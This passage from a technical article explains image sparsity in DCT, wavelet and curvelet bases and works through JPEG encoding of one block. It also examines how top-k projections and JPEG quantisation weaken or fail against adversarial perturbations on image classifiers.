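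The logarithms matter at realistic sizes. For images whose regions and edges have two continuous derivatives, *A Panorama on Multiscale Geometric Representations, Intertwining Spatial, Directional and Frequency Selectivity* (2011) gives the bound as M^(−2) log³M. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 terms cuts this bound by a factor of about 9, instead of the 16 it would be without the logarithm. Sampo (2012), in *Some refined results on convergence of curvelet transform*, removes the logarithm for images whose regions and edges have three continuous derivatives.

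No reasonable method can beat M^(−2) on this class of images. According to *Emerging applications of geometric multiscale analysis*, this limit also applies to methods that fit triangles to each picture's edges. The restriction to reasonable methods is necessary because any image is exactly 1-sparse in a basis whose first pattern is the image itself. Candès and Donoho prevent this by fixing an ordered list of patterns in advance and limiting how far down the list a method may search. *On the sample complexity of Fourier compressed sensing* (2026) still uses M^(−2) as the benchmark.

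Wavelets do better than Fourier waves only when the coefficients are chosen after seeing the image. *Shearlets and Optimally Sparse Approximations* (2011) shows that keeping all M wavelets down to a certain scale gives an error of M^(−1/2), the same as for Fourier waves. This rule resembles a low-pass filter, and most of the coefficients it keeps belong to fine wavelets in places without edges. A top-k projection keeps only the wavelets that lie on an edge.

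Photographs are less sparse than cartoons because they contain texture and objects of all sizes. A 1/f² power spectrum corresponds to p = ½ in the Fourier basis, compared with p = ¾ for the cartoon. These rates omit constant factors, so they don't determine which basis is best for a given picture when M is small.

### How the coefficient values are distributed

Measurements on blocks show another side of sparsity. Take one position in the 8 × 8 DCT, collect its coefficient from every block of a photograph and draw the histogram. For many images, the constant coefficient roughly follows a Gaussian curve, and the others come closer to a Laplacian, the double exponential mentioned earlier. With standard deviation σ, its density is

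$$P(c)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\,e^{-\sqrt2\,|c|/\sigma}.$$

The smaller half of the values then holds only 3.3% of the energy, compared with 7.1% for a Gaussian. Values beyond three standard deviations occur 1.4% of the time, about five times as often as under a Gaussian. Discarding most of the coefficients at a given position therefore loses little energy, but a few blocks have large coefficients there.

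Lam and Goodman (2000) wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had given a mathematical reason for this shape. They explained it with a doubly stochastic model, meaning one with randomness at two levels. Within a block, a DCT coefficient is a weighted sum of 64 pixels, and sums of many terms tend towards a Gaussian. The variance v of that Gaussian depends on the block's contrast, which is low in a patch of sky and high in foliage. If v follows an exponential distribution with mean σ², averaging over the blocks gives exactly the Laplacian:

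$$\int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-c^2/2v}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}\;\frac{e^{-v/\sigma^2}}{\sigma^2}\,dv=\frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\,e^{-\sqrt2\,|c|/\sigma}.$$

This agrees with Ruderman and Bialek's finding that dividing by the local contrast made their histogram nearly Gaussian. But the exact Laplacian depends on the exponential distribution of v, and a different mix of smooth and busy blocks would produce a different curve.

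*Distribution shape of two-dimensional DCT coefficients of natural images* fitted a more flexible family of distributions, with density proportional to exp(−|c/a|^β). The density is Gaussian at β = 2 and Laplacian at β = 1, and it has a sharper peak and heavier tails when β is below 1. This family fitted better than the Laplacian in χ² tests, which compare observed and predicted counts. Some improvement is expected from the extra parameter, but the Laplacian is evidently an approximation too.

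### Forty coefficients for a digit

Bafna and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on top-k projections of whole 28 × 28 images. On MNIST, with k = 40 (5.1% of the 784 coefficients), accuracy was less than 1% lower than with training on the originals. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing pictures of the same size, they used k = 35 (4.5%) and lost less than 2.5%.

These values of k reflect how many coefficients the classifier needs, and Bafna and colleagues do not report how much energy the projections retain. A network can tell the ten digits apart even when the strokes are blurred, especially if it was trained only on blurred ones. The researchers also tuned k for each dataset as part of a defence against altered pixels, and the defence's error bound improves as k shrinks. They kept fewer coefficients for the clothing pictures than for the digits, but accuracy fell more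 on the clothing, so the two values don't establish which dataset is sparser.

A stylised 1 gives a rough idea of how much energy the largest coefficients hold. The digit is an upright bar, 20 pixels tall, in the middle of a black 28 × 28 square, with brightness 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5 across its width. Its 40 largest DCT coefficients hold 97.5% of its energy, which makes it (40, 0.16)-sparse. The approximation is fairly loose, since the part left out has nearly a sixth of the length of the whole image.

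The bar is also an easy case because it is upright and centred, which makes every coefficient with an odd index zero. A slanted or curved stroke would probably need more than 40 coefficients for the same accuracy. But mean brightness explains little of the result, since the constant coefficient holds only 9% of the bar's energy, compared with 80% in the earlier example of a photograph.

Digits are also sparse in pixels, which is unusual for images. The bar lights 80 of the 784 pixels, so 80 pixel values describe it exactly, and its black background contributes nothing to the coefficients in any basis. The 40 brightest pixels hold 80% of its energy, less than the 40 largest DCT coefficients do. A photograph has few black pixels, so it is not nearly as sparse in the pixel basis.

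Several other features of digits keep their high frequencies weak. The strokes are smooth, with soft edges and no texture. They are also wide relative to the image, at three pixels out of 28. The black margin makes opposite borders match, so even the Fourier transform introduces no false jump there. Fashion-MNIST shares the small size and black background, but its garments fill more of the frame and have some texture.

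### Larger images and smaller blocks

Bafna and colleagues write that larger images are less sparse in Fourier bases, but that natural images remain sparse block by block. Their experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, used images of 224 × 224 pixels and a network already trained on the originals. They expected training on compressed versions to reduce accuracy too much.

"Less sparse" here has to refer to the number of coefficients needed, because under an exact 1/f² law the share needed falls as the image grows. Between a 256 × 256 image and a 1,024 × 1,024 one, the number of coefficients needed for half of the variance rises from about 400 to about 1,600, and the number needed for 90% rises from about 19,500 to about 237,000. Keeping only 40 coefficients, which is enough to recognise a digit, would blur a photograph of either size.

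Adding pixels to the same scene is also different from adding content. In *Efficient MPS representations and quantum circuits from the Fourier modes*, Jobst, Shen and colleagues (2023) used 1,058 photographs to test the effect of resolution. They cropped each photograph to a square, resized it to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and then repeatedly halved its width and height. They compressed the images with matrix-product states, which represent a long list of numbers as products of small matrices. The size of the matrices limits how much detail the representation can hold, much as k does for a projection.

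In two of the three encodings tested, a measure of the required matrix size levelled off once images reached about 64 × 64 pixels, so sampling a scene more finely added little for the matrices to store. This is compatible with Bafna and colleagues' observation, since a photograph of a street contains far more detail than a digit at any resolution.

Jobst and colleagues' explanation is less secure than the measurement. They derive their error bounds for images whose Fourier coefficients fall faster than 1/(|j₁||j₂|), and state that a wide range of natural images qualifies. To meet that condition, the coefficients must fall by a factor of more than 10,000 between the frequencies (1, 1) and (100, 100). They fall by a factor of 100 under the 1/f² law, and by about 1,000 for the edge of a disc. A picture with curved edges would therefore violate the condition at high enough frequencies.

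Dividing a large image into blocks helps because an edge then requires extra coefficients only in the blocks it crosses. For example, a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image of a white disc 512 pixels across on a black background divides into 16,384 blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and the disc's edge crosses about 256 of them. Even if each of those blocks needs all 64 of its coefficients, and each of the roughly 3,100 blocks inside the disc needs one, fewer than 20,000 coefficients, or 1.9% of the total, reproduce the image exactly. The same number of low-frequency waves across the whole image would miss about 0.5% of the energy, nearly all of it at the edge.

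The advantage disappears if a rough picture is enough. About 5,000 whole-image waves capture 99% of the disc's energy, whereas the block code needs about 3,100 coefficients for the interior alone, plus more for the edge. If the background isn't black, the block code also needs a constant coefficient for every block, so it needs at least one in 64 of all coefficients, or 1.6%.

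## How JPEG turns sparsity into fewer bits

A JPEG file stores a picture's block coefficients as integers. Most of them are zero, and the zeros take up very little space. The Joint Photographic Experts Group, a committee formed in 1986, designed the format. ITU published the standard as *Information technology* (1992), and ISO/IEC published the same text in 1993. This section describes the baseline mode, which every DCT-based JPEG decoder must support.

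### From colours to coefficients

An encoder usually begins by replacing the red, green and blue values of each pixel with one brightness value, called luma, and two chroma values, which record how far blue and red depart from the luma. Luma is a weighted average, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. ITU leaves the choice of colour space to the application, but the widely used library of the Independent JPEG Group makes this conversion by default. The library's defaults, set in *jcparam.c* (Lane, 1991), also store only one pair of chroma values for each 2 × 2 square of pixels. This reduces three numbers per pixel to 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5, which halves the data before any transform.

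The encoder then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values, subtracts 128 from every value to centre the range on zero, and applies the DCT to each block. The standard's formula is the orthonormal DCT with d = 8. Subtracting 128 lowers the constant coefficient by 8 × 128 = 1,024 and leaves the other 63 unchanged.

Nearly all of the deliberate loss after that comes from one operation. The encoder divides each coefficient c by its quantisation step q and rounds to the nearest integer, and the decoder later multiplies by q again:

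$$k=\operatorname{round}(c/q),\qquad \tilde c=q\,k .$$

JPEG rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of its quantization step q. Coefficients smaller than q/2 in magnitude therefore become zero, and no coefficient changes by more than q/2.

Each of the 64 positions in a block has its own step. The table shows the standard's example steps for luma, with rows labelled by vertical frequency and columns by horizontal frequency.

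| Frequency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical 0 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| Vertical 1 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| Vertical 2 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
| Vertical 3 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
| Vertical 4 | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
| Vertical 5 | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
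| Vertical 6 | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
| Vertical 7 | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

The steps are between 10 and 16 in the low-frequency corner and around 100 in the opposite corner, but they don't rise evenly. The smallest is at (0, 2), and the largest, 121, is at (6, 5). ISO/IEC bases the values on psychovisual thresholding, which measures how strong a pattern must be before a viewer notices it. ISO/IEC gives the table only as an example and warns that it may not suit a particular application. A companion table for chroma is coarser, with 51 of its 64 steps set to 99.

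### One block from pixels to bits

Take a block in which the blurred corner of a slightly brighter object covers the lower right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}
90&90&90&90&90&90&90&90\\
90&90&90&90&90&90&90&90\\
90&90&90&90&93&96&99&99\\
90&90&90&90&97&104&111&111\\
90&90&90&90&100&110&120&120\\
90&90&90&90&102&114&126&126\\
90&90&90&90&102&114&126&126\\
90&90&90&90&102&114&126&126
\end{pmatrix}$$

After the subtraction of 128, its DCT coefficients are, to one decimal place,

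$$\begin{pmatrix}
-241.0&-66.8&22.1&6.0&-7.0&0.5&-1.6&4.0\\
-43.5&46.1&-15.2&-4.2&4.8&-0.4&1.1&-2.7\\
-9.2&9.7&-3.2&-0.9&1.0&-0.1&0.2&-0.6\\
4.5&-4.8&1.6&0.4&-0.5&0.0&-0.1&0.3\\
2.3&-2.4&0.8&0.2&-0.3&0.0&-0.1&0.1\\
1.4&-1.4&0.5&0.1&-0.2&0.0&0.0&0.1\\
1.4&-1.4&0.5&0.1&-0.2&0.0&0.0&0.1\\
-0.3&0.4&-0.1&0.0&0.0&0.0&0.0&0.0
\end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing by the steps and rounding leaves eight integers that differ from zero, all in the top left 3 × 3 corner:

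$$\begin{pmatrix}
-15&-6&2\\
-4&4&-1\\
-1&1&0
\end{pmatrix}.$$

The other 56 of the 64 coefficients round to zero. The coefficient at (1, 0) is −43.5, and dividing it by its step of 12 gives −3.62, which rounds to −4. The coefficient at (0, 4) is −7.0, which is less than half its step of 24, so it rounds to zero.

The encoder now reads the integers along a zigzag path that starts at the constant coefficient and moves along successive diagonals towards the high frequencies. This gives

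−15, −6, −4, −1, 4, 2, 0, −1, 1,

followed by 55 zeros. The zigzag puts the positions most likely to be zero at the end, where a single end-of-block symbol replaces them all.

For each nonzero integer after the constant coefficient, the encoder writes a symbol for the number of zeros just before it and the number of bits its value needs, followed by the value's own bits. Huffman coding gives the most common symbols the shortest codes. In the standard's sample code table, which Lane includes, the code for "no zeros before, one bit" is two bits long, the code for "no zeros before, three bits" is three bits long, and the end-of-block code is four bits long. The −6 therefore takes six bits, three for its symbol and three for its value. All the integers after the constant coefficient, together with the end-of-block symbol, take 37 bits.

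Neighbouring blocks tend to have similar average brightness, so the encoder handles the constant coefficient separately and stores only its change from the previous block. If the block to the left is flat at brightness 90, its constant coefficient is −304, which quantises to −19. The change from −19 to this block's −15 is 4, which takes another 6 bits to store.

The whole block takes 43 bits (about 0.67 per pixel), compared with 512 in the original. If the flat block follows another block of uniform brightness 90, it takes only 6 bits, two to record that the constant coefficient hasn't changed and four to end the block.

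Decoding runs the steps backwards. The decoder reads the bits, multiplies each integer by its step, applies the inverse DCT, adds 128 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 255. For colour pictures, it also enlarges the chroma channels to full size and converts back to red, green and blue. Our block comes back as

$$\begin{pmatrix}
91&90&89&88&87&86&85&84\\
90&90&90&89&90&90&91&91\\
90&90&90&92&94&97&100&102\\
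89&89&91&94&98&104&110&113\\
89&89&91&95&101&110&118&123\\
90&89&91&95&102&112&122&128\\
90&90&90&94&102&113&124&130\\
90&90&90&94&102&113&124&131
\end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest error is at the top right, where the brightness is 84 instead of 90. The few remaining waves can't be flat in one part of the block and steep in another, so some of the object's variation appears in the background. The root-mean-square error is about 2.2 grey levels.

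Because the DCT is orthonormal, we can divide this error between its two causes. The squared errors in the coefficients add up to 298, of which 233 comes from the 56 coefficients that became zero and 65 from rounding the other eight. Rounding changed the coefficient at (2, 0) from −9.2 to −14, increasing its magnitude by about half.

### The quality setting

Most programs let the user choose a quality from 1 to 100 instead of 64 separate steps. Lane turns the quality Q into a percentage S, and multiplies the example table by it:

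$$S=\begin{cases}\lfloor 5000/Q\rfloor & Q<50\\ 200-2Q & Q\ge 50\end{cases}\qquad
q_Q=\Big\lfloor \frac{S\,q+50}{100}\Big\rfloor .$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and the result must be at least 1 and, in baseline mode, at most 255. Quality 50 leaves the example table unchanged, so the worked block above uses quality 50.

| Quality | S | Step at (0, 0) | Step at (7, 7) | Zeros in the worked block |
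|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500% | 80 | 255 | 60 |
| 50 | 100% | 16 | 99 | 56 |
| 75 | 50% | 8 | 50 | 52 |
| 90 | 20% | 3 | 20 | 47 |
| 100 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 32 |

The library's default is 75, which halves the steps. ISO/IEC says an image compressed with halved steps is usually nearly indistinguishable from its source.

A five-point increase in quality reduces S by a larger proportion near the top of the scale. Going from 90 to 95 halves S, while going from 50 to 55 reduces it by only a tenth. The JPEG standard doesn't define this scale. A JPEG file records the steps rather than the quality number, and a program that starts from another table can use different steps at the same quality number. Reporting only "quality 75" therefore specifies an experiment's compression only if the reader also knows which software was used.

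### Where the saving comes from

In *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018) attribute JPEG's savings to three kinds of redundancy: some symbols are more common than others, neighbouring pixels are similar, and people don't see fine detail well. They credit run-length coding with exploiting the similarity of neighbouring pixels, but this leaves out the DCT's part. The long runs of zeros exist only after the DCT has turned similar pixels into small coefficients.

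The worked block shows roughly how much each part contributes. At quality 100, every step is 1, so the encoder only rounds coefficients to whole numbers. This changes no coefficient by more than a half, so the root-mean-square error in the pixels is at most half a grey level. Even so, 32 of the 64 coefficients round to zero, and the block takes 208 bits with the sample code tables. The smoothness of the picture and the short codes for common symbols therefore compress the block by a factor of about 2.5 with very little error.

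Raising the steps to those of quality 50 reduces the 208 bits to 43, a further factor of nearly five, but introduces the 2.2 grey levels of error. That error is acceptable as long as viewers don't object to it, so human vision limits how large the steps can be. But larger steps save bits without ruining the picture only because most coefficients were already small.

If the block instead held 64 independent Gaussian pixels of the same variance, JPEG at quality 50 would still set most coefficients to zero. On average, only about ten of the 63 non-constant coefficients would survive, not many more than the seven that survived in the smooth block. But the survivors would hold only about 36% of the variance, compared with 97.6% in the smooth block.

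Visual thresholds also determine how the error is divided among frequencies, so the table allows errors several times larger at high frequencies than at low ones. In the worked block, a uniform step of 16 at all 64 positions would leave the same eight coefficients. But where a picture has fine texture, the table removes high-frequency coefficients that a uniform step of 16 would keep.

Discarding three quarters of the chroma values is acceptable mainly because people see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour. A photograph with sharp colour boundaries loses information at this step even if its luma is sparse.

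### JPEG, top-k projection and low-pass filtering

JPEG fixes its quantization steps, so the number of coefficients it keeps varies from block to block. It keeps every coefficient larger than half the step for that coefficient, so a flat block may keep one and a block of foliage may keep dozens. Bafna and colleagues remark in a footnote that JPEG "essentially does such a top-k projection". This doesn't hold in general, but it is a fair description of the worked block, where the eight coefficients JPEG kept were also the eight largest.

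The two methods therefore make different guarantees. A top-k projection limits the number of coefficients, and its error can be as large as the picture's complexity makes it. JPEG limits the error in each coefficient and lets their number vary. With the example luma table, the length of the error in a block can't exceed half the length of the list of steps,

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\textstyle\sum q^2}\approx 268 ,$$

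apart from the final rounding of the pixels. This equals about 34 grey levels per pixel in the root-mean-square sense, so it is a loose limit. The error in our block had a length of about 17. An exact top-8 projection would have had an error of about 15, since it would have kept the eight survivors without rounding them.

JPEG tends to suppress high frequencies, as Aydemir and colleagues describe, but it is not a low-pass filter, because it can keep any frequency. Adding fine vertical stripes to the worked block shows the difference. If we brighten the first, third, fifth and seventh columns by 3 grey levels and darken the other four by 3, the coefficient at (0, 7), the highest purely horizontal frequency, rises from 4.0 to 25.7.

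That makes it the fifth largest coefficient in the block, so a top-9 projection would keep it. But at quality 50, the quantization step at its position is 61, and any value smaller than 30.5 in magnitude rounds to zero. JPEG therefore discards it while keeping nine others, the weakest of which is only −9.2.

If the stripes are 4 grey levels strong instead of 3, the coefficient becomes 32.9. Dividing by 61 and rounding now gives 1, which the decoder multiplies by 61, so the decoded stripes are nearly twice as strong as the originals. A low-pass filter that kept only the first nine coefficients on the zigzag path would have removed the stripes at either strength.

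| | Top-k projection | Low-pass filter | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The number of coefficients kept | The frequencies kept | A step for each frequency |
| Coefficient c survives if | It is among the k largest | Its frequency is on the list | It is larger than q/2 |
| Value of a survivor | Unchanged | Unchanged | The nearest multiple of q |
| Coefficient of 25.7 at (0, 7), k = 9 | 25.7 | 0 | 0 |
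| Coefficient of 32.9 at (0, 7), k = 9 | 32.9 | 0 | 61 |

The surviving stripe also shows how much more compactly the code represents ordinary pictures. Nineteen zeros now separate the coefficient at (0, 7) from the previous nonzero integer on the zigzag path. The sample code table uses 11 bits for the first sixteen zeros, 6 for a symbol that covers the other three and the size of the value, and 1 for the value itself. That makes 18 bits, six times the 3 bits used for a ±1 immediately after another nonzero integer.

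Ordinary encoders follow the half-step rule, but the format doesn't require it. ISO/IEC makes the decoder's multiplication mandatory but gives the encoder's rounding only as guidance. An encoder may therefore set an isolated coefficient that takes many bits to store to zero, even if it exceeds half its step, and any standard decoder will still read the file.

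## What discarding coefficients does to a small perturbation

A fixed projection P keeps k chosen coefficients and deletes the rest, so it maps the perturbed image x + e to Px + Pe. How much of the perturbation survives, measured by the size of Pe, depends almost entirely on how e was chosen.

### Random noise and the worst case

Suppose that every pixel moves up or down by η, with independent random signs. Each coefficient of e is then a sum of n random terms, and since every basis pattern has length one, its mean is zero and its variance is η². That holds for any pattern in any orthonormal basis. The whole perturbation has energy nη² and the k kept coefficients have an expected energy of kη², so

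$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|Pe\|^2}{\|e\|^2}=\frac{k}{n}.$$

Bafna and colleagues kept 40 of 784 coefficients for handwritten digits. This leaves 5.1% of the perturbation's energy and 22.6% of its length. At η = 0.25, the perturbation shrinks from a length of 7 to about 1.6.

This calculation depends on how many coefficients are kept, not on their frequencies. Keeping the 40 highest frequencies would remove just as much random noise, but it would also destroy the digit. Sparsity helps only by allowing a small k that leaves the image recognisable.

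Instead of random signs, an attacker can use any weighted sum e of the kept patterns. The projection leaves it unchanged (Pe = e), and the attacker can scale it to fit any budget. The simplest example is brightening every pixel by η, which changes only the constant coefficient and has length η√n, the greatest that an L∞ budget of η allows. A gentle shading from left to right survives just as well and may affect a classifier more.

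More sophisticated processing can't repair this. Bafna and colleagues state that no algorithm can give a good solution if the noise has only an L∞ limit. Suppose two clean images are built from the same k patterns and differ by at most η at every pixel. An attacker can turn the first into the second, and the result is an ordinary sparse image with no trace of tampering. A defence can then succeed only if the classifier gives both images the same label.

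### The effect on a linear classifier

A linear classifier makes the trade-off exact. The earlier limit of ηmn on the change in its score w·x can be written as η‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With a projection in front, the change is w·Pe. An orthogonal projection is symmetric, so this equals (Pw)·e, and the attacker's largest effect becomes

$$\max_{\|e\|_\infty\le\eta} |w\cdot Pe|=\eta\,\|Pw\|_1 ,$$

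which e = η sign(Pw) achieves. An attacker who knows about the projection therefore follows the signs of the projected weights instead of the original ones.

‖Pw‖₁ is usually smaller than ‖w‖₁, but it can be larger. For example, suppose we keep the first two DCT coefficients of a row of four pixels, and the classifier depends only on the first pixel, so that w = (1, 0, 0, 0). The projected weights Pw are (0.68, 0.43, 0.07, −0.18), whose absolute values add up to 1.35. Because the projection mixes the pixels, the attacker can now use all four to alter the first, which increases the largest change they can cause in the classifier's output by 35%.

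In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) calculated the effect of a "sparsifying front end", averaged over random classifier weights. The front end is a top-k projection placed before the classifier. They assumed the ideal case described earlier, where the image is exactly k-sparse and the perturbation doesn't change which coefficients are kept. They also assumed that the weights are independent, with mean and median zero.

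An attacker who knows w but not the projection uses the perturbation η sign(w), which changes the score by η sign(w)·Pw. On average, each pixel contributes ημ times its diagonal entry of P, where μ is the average absolute weight, and the terms that pair different pixels average to zero. The diagonal entries of P add up to k, so the expected change is ημk, compared with ημn without the projection. The projection therefore reduces the attack's expected effect to k/n of its original size, or 5.1% when 40 of 784 coefficients are kept.

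Marzi and colleagues prove that even when the attacker knows the projection, the perturbation's effect grows no faster than k times a power of log n. The proof requires localised patterns, whose absolute entries sum to at most a constant multiple of log n. Wavelets fit this condition much better than whole-image cosines. A DCT pattern covers the whole picture, so its absolute entries sum to between about 0.8√n and √n.

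With Gaussian weights we can estimate how much this costs. The entries of Pw have an average variance of k/n times that of the original weights. If P treats all pixels about equally, as a set of whole-image waves roughly does, then

$$\frac{\|Pw\|_1}{\|w\|_1}\approx\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} .$$

When 40 of the 784 coefficients are kept, the aware attacker retains about 22% of the original effect, more than four times what the unaware attacker retains. If the kept patterns were 40 single pixels instead, both would retain 5.1%, because the attacker could only perturb those pixels.

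Real classifiers don't have random weights, and this weakens the theorem when a linear support vector machine (SVM) is trained on projected images. An SVM looks for the widest gap between two classes, and its weights are a weighted sum of its training images. If all those images were projected with the same fixed P, then Pw = w, and the projection doesn't reduce ‖w‖₁. Any gain has to come from the retrained classifier having smaller weights relative to the gap between the classes. A top-k projection leaves more room for a reduction, because it keeps different coefficients for different images, and w usually includes patterns that it drops from a particular image.

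### Experiments with sparsifying front ends

Marzi and colleagues tested this defense on a linear SVM that separates 3s from 7s in MNIST. They kept 2% of the coefficients in a wavelet basis and retrained the SVM on the projected images. They limited the perturbation to 0.25 on pixels that ran from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to 0.125 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Without the projection, the attack reduced accuracy from 98.20% to zero. With it, accuracy fell by about 1% when the attacker ignored the projection and by about 4% when the attacker accounted for it.

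The longer paper, *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, repeated the test with a different wavelet and a perturbation budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. The undefended SVM's accuracy fell from 98.64% to 0.25%, while the defended SVM scored 98.37% against the unaware attacker and 95.37% against the aware one. The aware attacker lowered accuracy more, as the theory predicts, but classifying one pair of digits with a linear classifier is an easy setting.

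The paper extends the analysis to a common type of neural network that is piecewise linear because each neuron either passes on a weighted sum or outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network computes a linear function with effective weights w(x), and the earlier analysis applies. The approximation gets worse as a perturbation makes more neurons switch, and a strong attacker may try to switch as many as possible.

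The results were correspondingly weaker for a four-layer network that classified all ten digits. The front end kept 3.5% of the wavelet coefficients, and clean accuracy fell only from 99.31% to 98.97%.

| Attack with L∞ budget 0.2 | No defence | Front end |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 42.01% | 85.35% |
| Single step using the effective weights | 28.43% | 78.27% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 random starts | 5.12% | 61.04% |

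Accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 5% to 61% without training on attacked images, but the attack still succeeded on nearly four images in ten. Under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which doesn't limit the change to a single pixel, accuracy fell to 0.92%. This doesn't contradict the table, because 94.18% of those perturbed images exceeded the L∞ budget of 0.2.

### When the perturbation changes which coefficients survive

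The analysis so far treats the set of kept coefficients as fixed. But a top-k projection selects that set after the attack, so an attacker can try to change it by shrinking one coefficient and enlarging another.

An L∞ perturbation of size η can move the coefficient of a pattern ψ by at most η‖ψ‖₁. If the clean image is exactly k-sparse and λ is its smallest nonzero coefficient in magnitude, the kept set therefore can't change as long as

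$$\lambda>2\eta\,\max_\psi\|\psi\|_1 .$$

The factor of 2 is there because the attacker can weaken a kept coefficient and strengthen a deleted one at the same time. Marzi and colleagues call this the high signal-to-noise regime, and it gives a second reason to prefer localised patterns.

The condition is very hard to meet for whole-image cosines. The constant pattern of a 28 × 28 image has ‖ψ‖₁ = 28, so at η = 0.1 every kept coefficient would have to exceed 5.6. Forty such coefficients would have a combined length of more than 35, while the stylised digit 1 from earlier has a total length of only 7.1. With k = 40, an image of that length can't meet the condition at any η above 0.02. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so failing it means only that a change is possible.

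Real images are only approximately sparse, so the weakest kept coefficient is often barely larger than the strongest deleted one, and a small perturbation can swap them. Swapping two nearly equal coefficients loses little of the image. Displacing a strong coefficient does more damage, and the projection can then move the image further from the original than the perturbation did. Suppose the projection keeps only the largest coefficient (k = 1) and an image has coefficients 1 and 0. Adding −0.5 to the first and 0.51 to the second is a perturbation of length 0.71, and it leaves 0.5 and 0.51. The projection deletes the first and keeps the second, which gives 0 and 0.51, at a distance of 1.12 from the original.

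If the clean image x is exactly k-sparse, this amplification is at most a factor of two. The top-k projection returns the k-sparse image closest to x + e. Since x is k-sparse, the output is no further from x + e than x is, so it is within ‖e‖ of x + e. By the triangle inequality, the output is within 2‖e‖ of x.

The guarantees for more elaborate recovery methods are no more reassuring for perturbations this small. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, study basis pursuit, which looks for the coefficients whose absolute values have the smallest sum, among those that match the observed image to within the L2 budget. For an exactly k-sparse image, they prove that the error is at most six times the budget. Leaving the attacked image alone gives an error no larger than the budget, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

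For L∞ attacks, Dhaliwal and Hambrook add a second limit, η₂, on the perturbation's largest coefficient, and bound the error of another recovery method by 6√k·η₂. This limit avoids the impossibility result by ruling out large changes along any one pattern. But at k = 40 the bound is about 38η₂. If a perturbation changes all 784 pixels by η, its largest coefficient is at least η, so the bound is at least 38η, which exceeds the perturbation's length of 28η. The theorem becomes useful when k is a much smaller fraction of n.

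*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* found that, in its wavelet experiments, the sets of coefficients kept before and after attack approximately matched for most images. The overlap was distributed almost identically whether the defence failed or worked, so changes to the set don't explain most of the failures. Accounting for these changes still made the attack somewhat stronger. Projected gradient descent left the network with 65.48% accuracy when it took gradients through a projection onto the current set, and 61.04% when it re-estimated the set repeatedly within each step.

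### Perturbations against JPEG's quantisation steps

JPEG rounds each coefficient to a multiple of its own step, so whether a perturbation survives depends on how far the attacker's pixel budget can move a particular coefficient. As an example, take a flat 8 × 8 block with a brightness of 128 and the steps in the standard's example table for brightness. All 64 coefficients are zero before the attack, and the perturbation survives rounding only if it pushes at least one of them past half its step.

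If each pixel moves by 8 grey levels with a random sign, each coefficient of the perturbation has a standard deviation of 8. At the highest frequency, the step is 99, so the noise must exceed half the step, or 49.5, to survive. That is more than six standard deviations, so JPEG almost always removes it. At (0, 1), the lowest horizontal frequency, the step is 11, and about half of all perturbations exceed the 5.5 needed to survive.

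Across the whole block, about six of the 64 coefficients remain nonzero on average. They have a little over 40% as much energy as the original noise, because a value just above half a step rounds up to the full step. A low-pass filter that kept six fixed coefficients would leave about 9% of the energy. JPEG at this setting therefore reduces random noise much less than you would expect from the number of coefficients it sets to zero.

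An attacker who knows the table can concentrate the budget on one coefficient. The signs of the highest-frequency pattern form a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard. With 8 grey levels per pixel, a checkerboard gives that coefficient a value of

$$8\,\|\psi_{7,7}\|_1\approx 8\times 6.57\approx 52.5 ,$$

just over the 49.5 it needs. It rounds to one step, and the decoder returns 99. The decoded pattern reaches about 24 grey levels in the middle of the block and fades to less than 1 in the corners, so JPEG has made the perturbation stronger where it is strongest. At 4 grey levels, the coefficient reaches only 26.3. None of the checkerboard's other coefficients exceeds half its step either, so the block comes back perfectly flat.

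At lower frequencies, a much smaller perturbation survives rounding. If the attacker brightens the left half of the block by one grey level and darkens the right half by one, the coefficient at (0, 1) becomes 7.2, which rounds to 11, one quantization step. If each coefficient starts at zero and is considered separately, the number that the attacker could push past half a step rises quickly with the budget.

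| Largest change per pixel | Coefficients within reach, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 7 |
| 4 grey levels | 29 |
| 8 grey levels | 61 |

The attacker has another way to get a perturbation through a block with some content. *Feature Distillation* (2018) proposes a version of JPEG for defending neural networks. It notes that a quantization step larger than the perturbation's coefficient would ideally eliminate that coefficient, but warns that rounding error may prevent this because the image's coefficients are usually much larger than the perturbation's.

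Rounding can enlarge a small perturbation, as the corner block worked through earlier shows. Its coefficient at (1, 0) was −43.5, which decoded as −48 with a step of 12. Adding 2 gives −41.5, which decodes as −36, so a change of 2 before rounding becomes a change of 12 after decoding.

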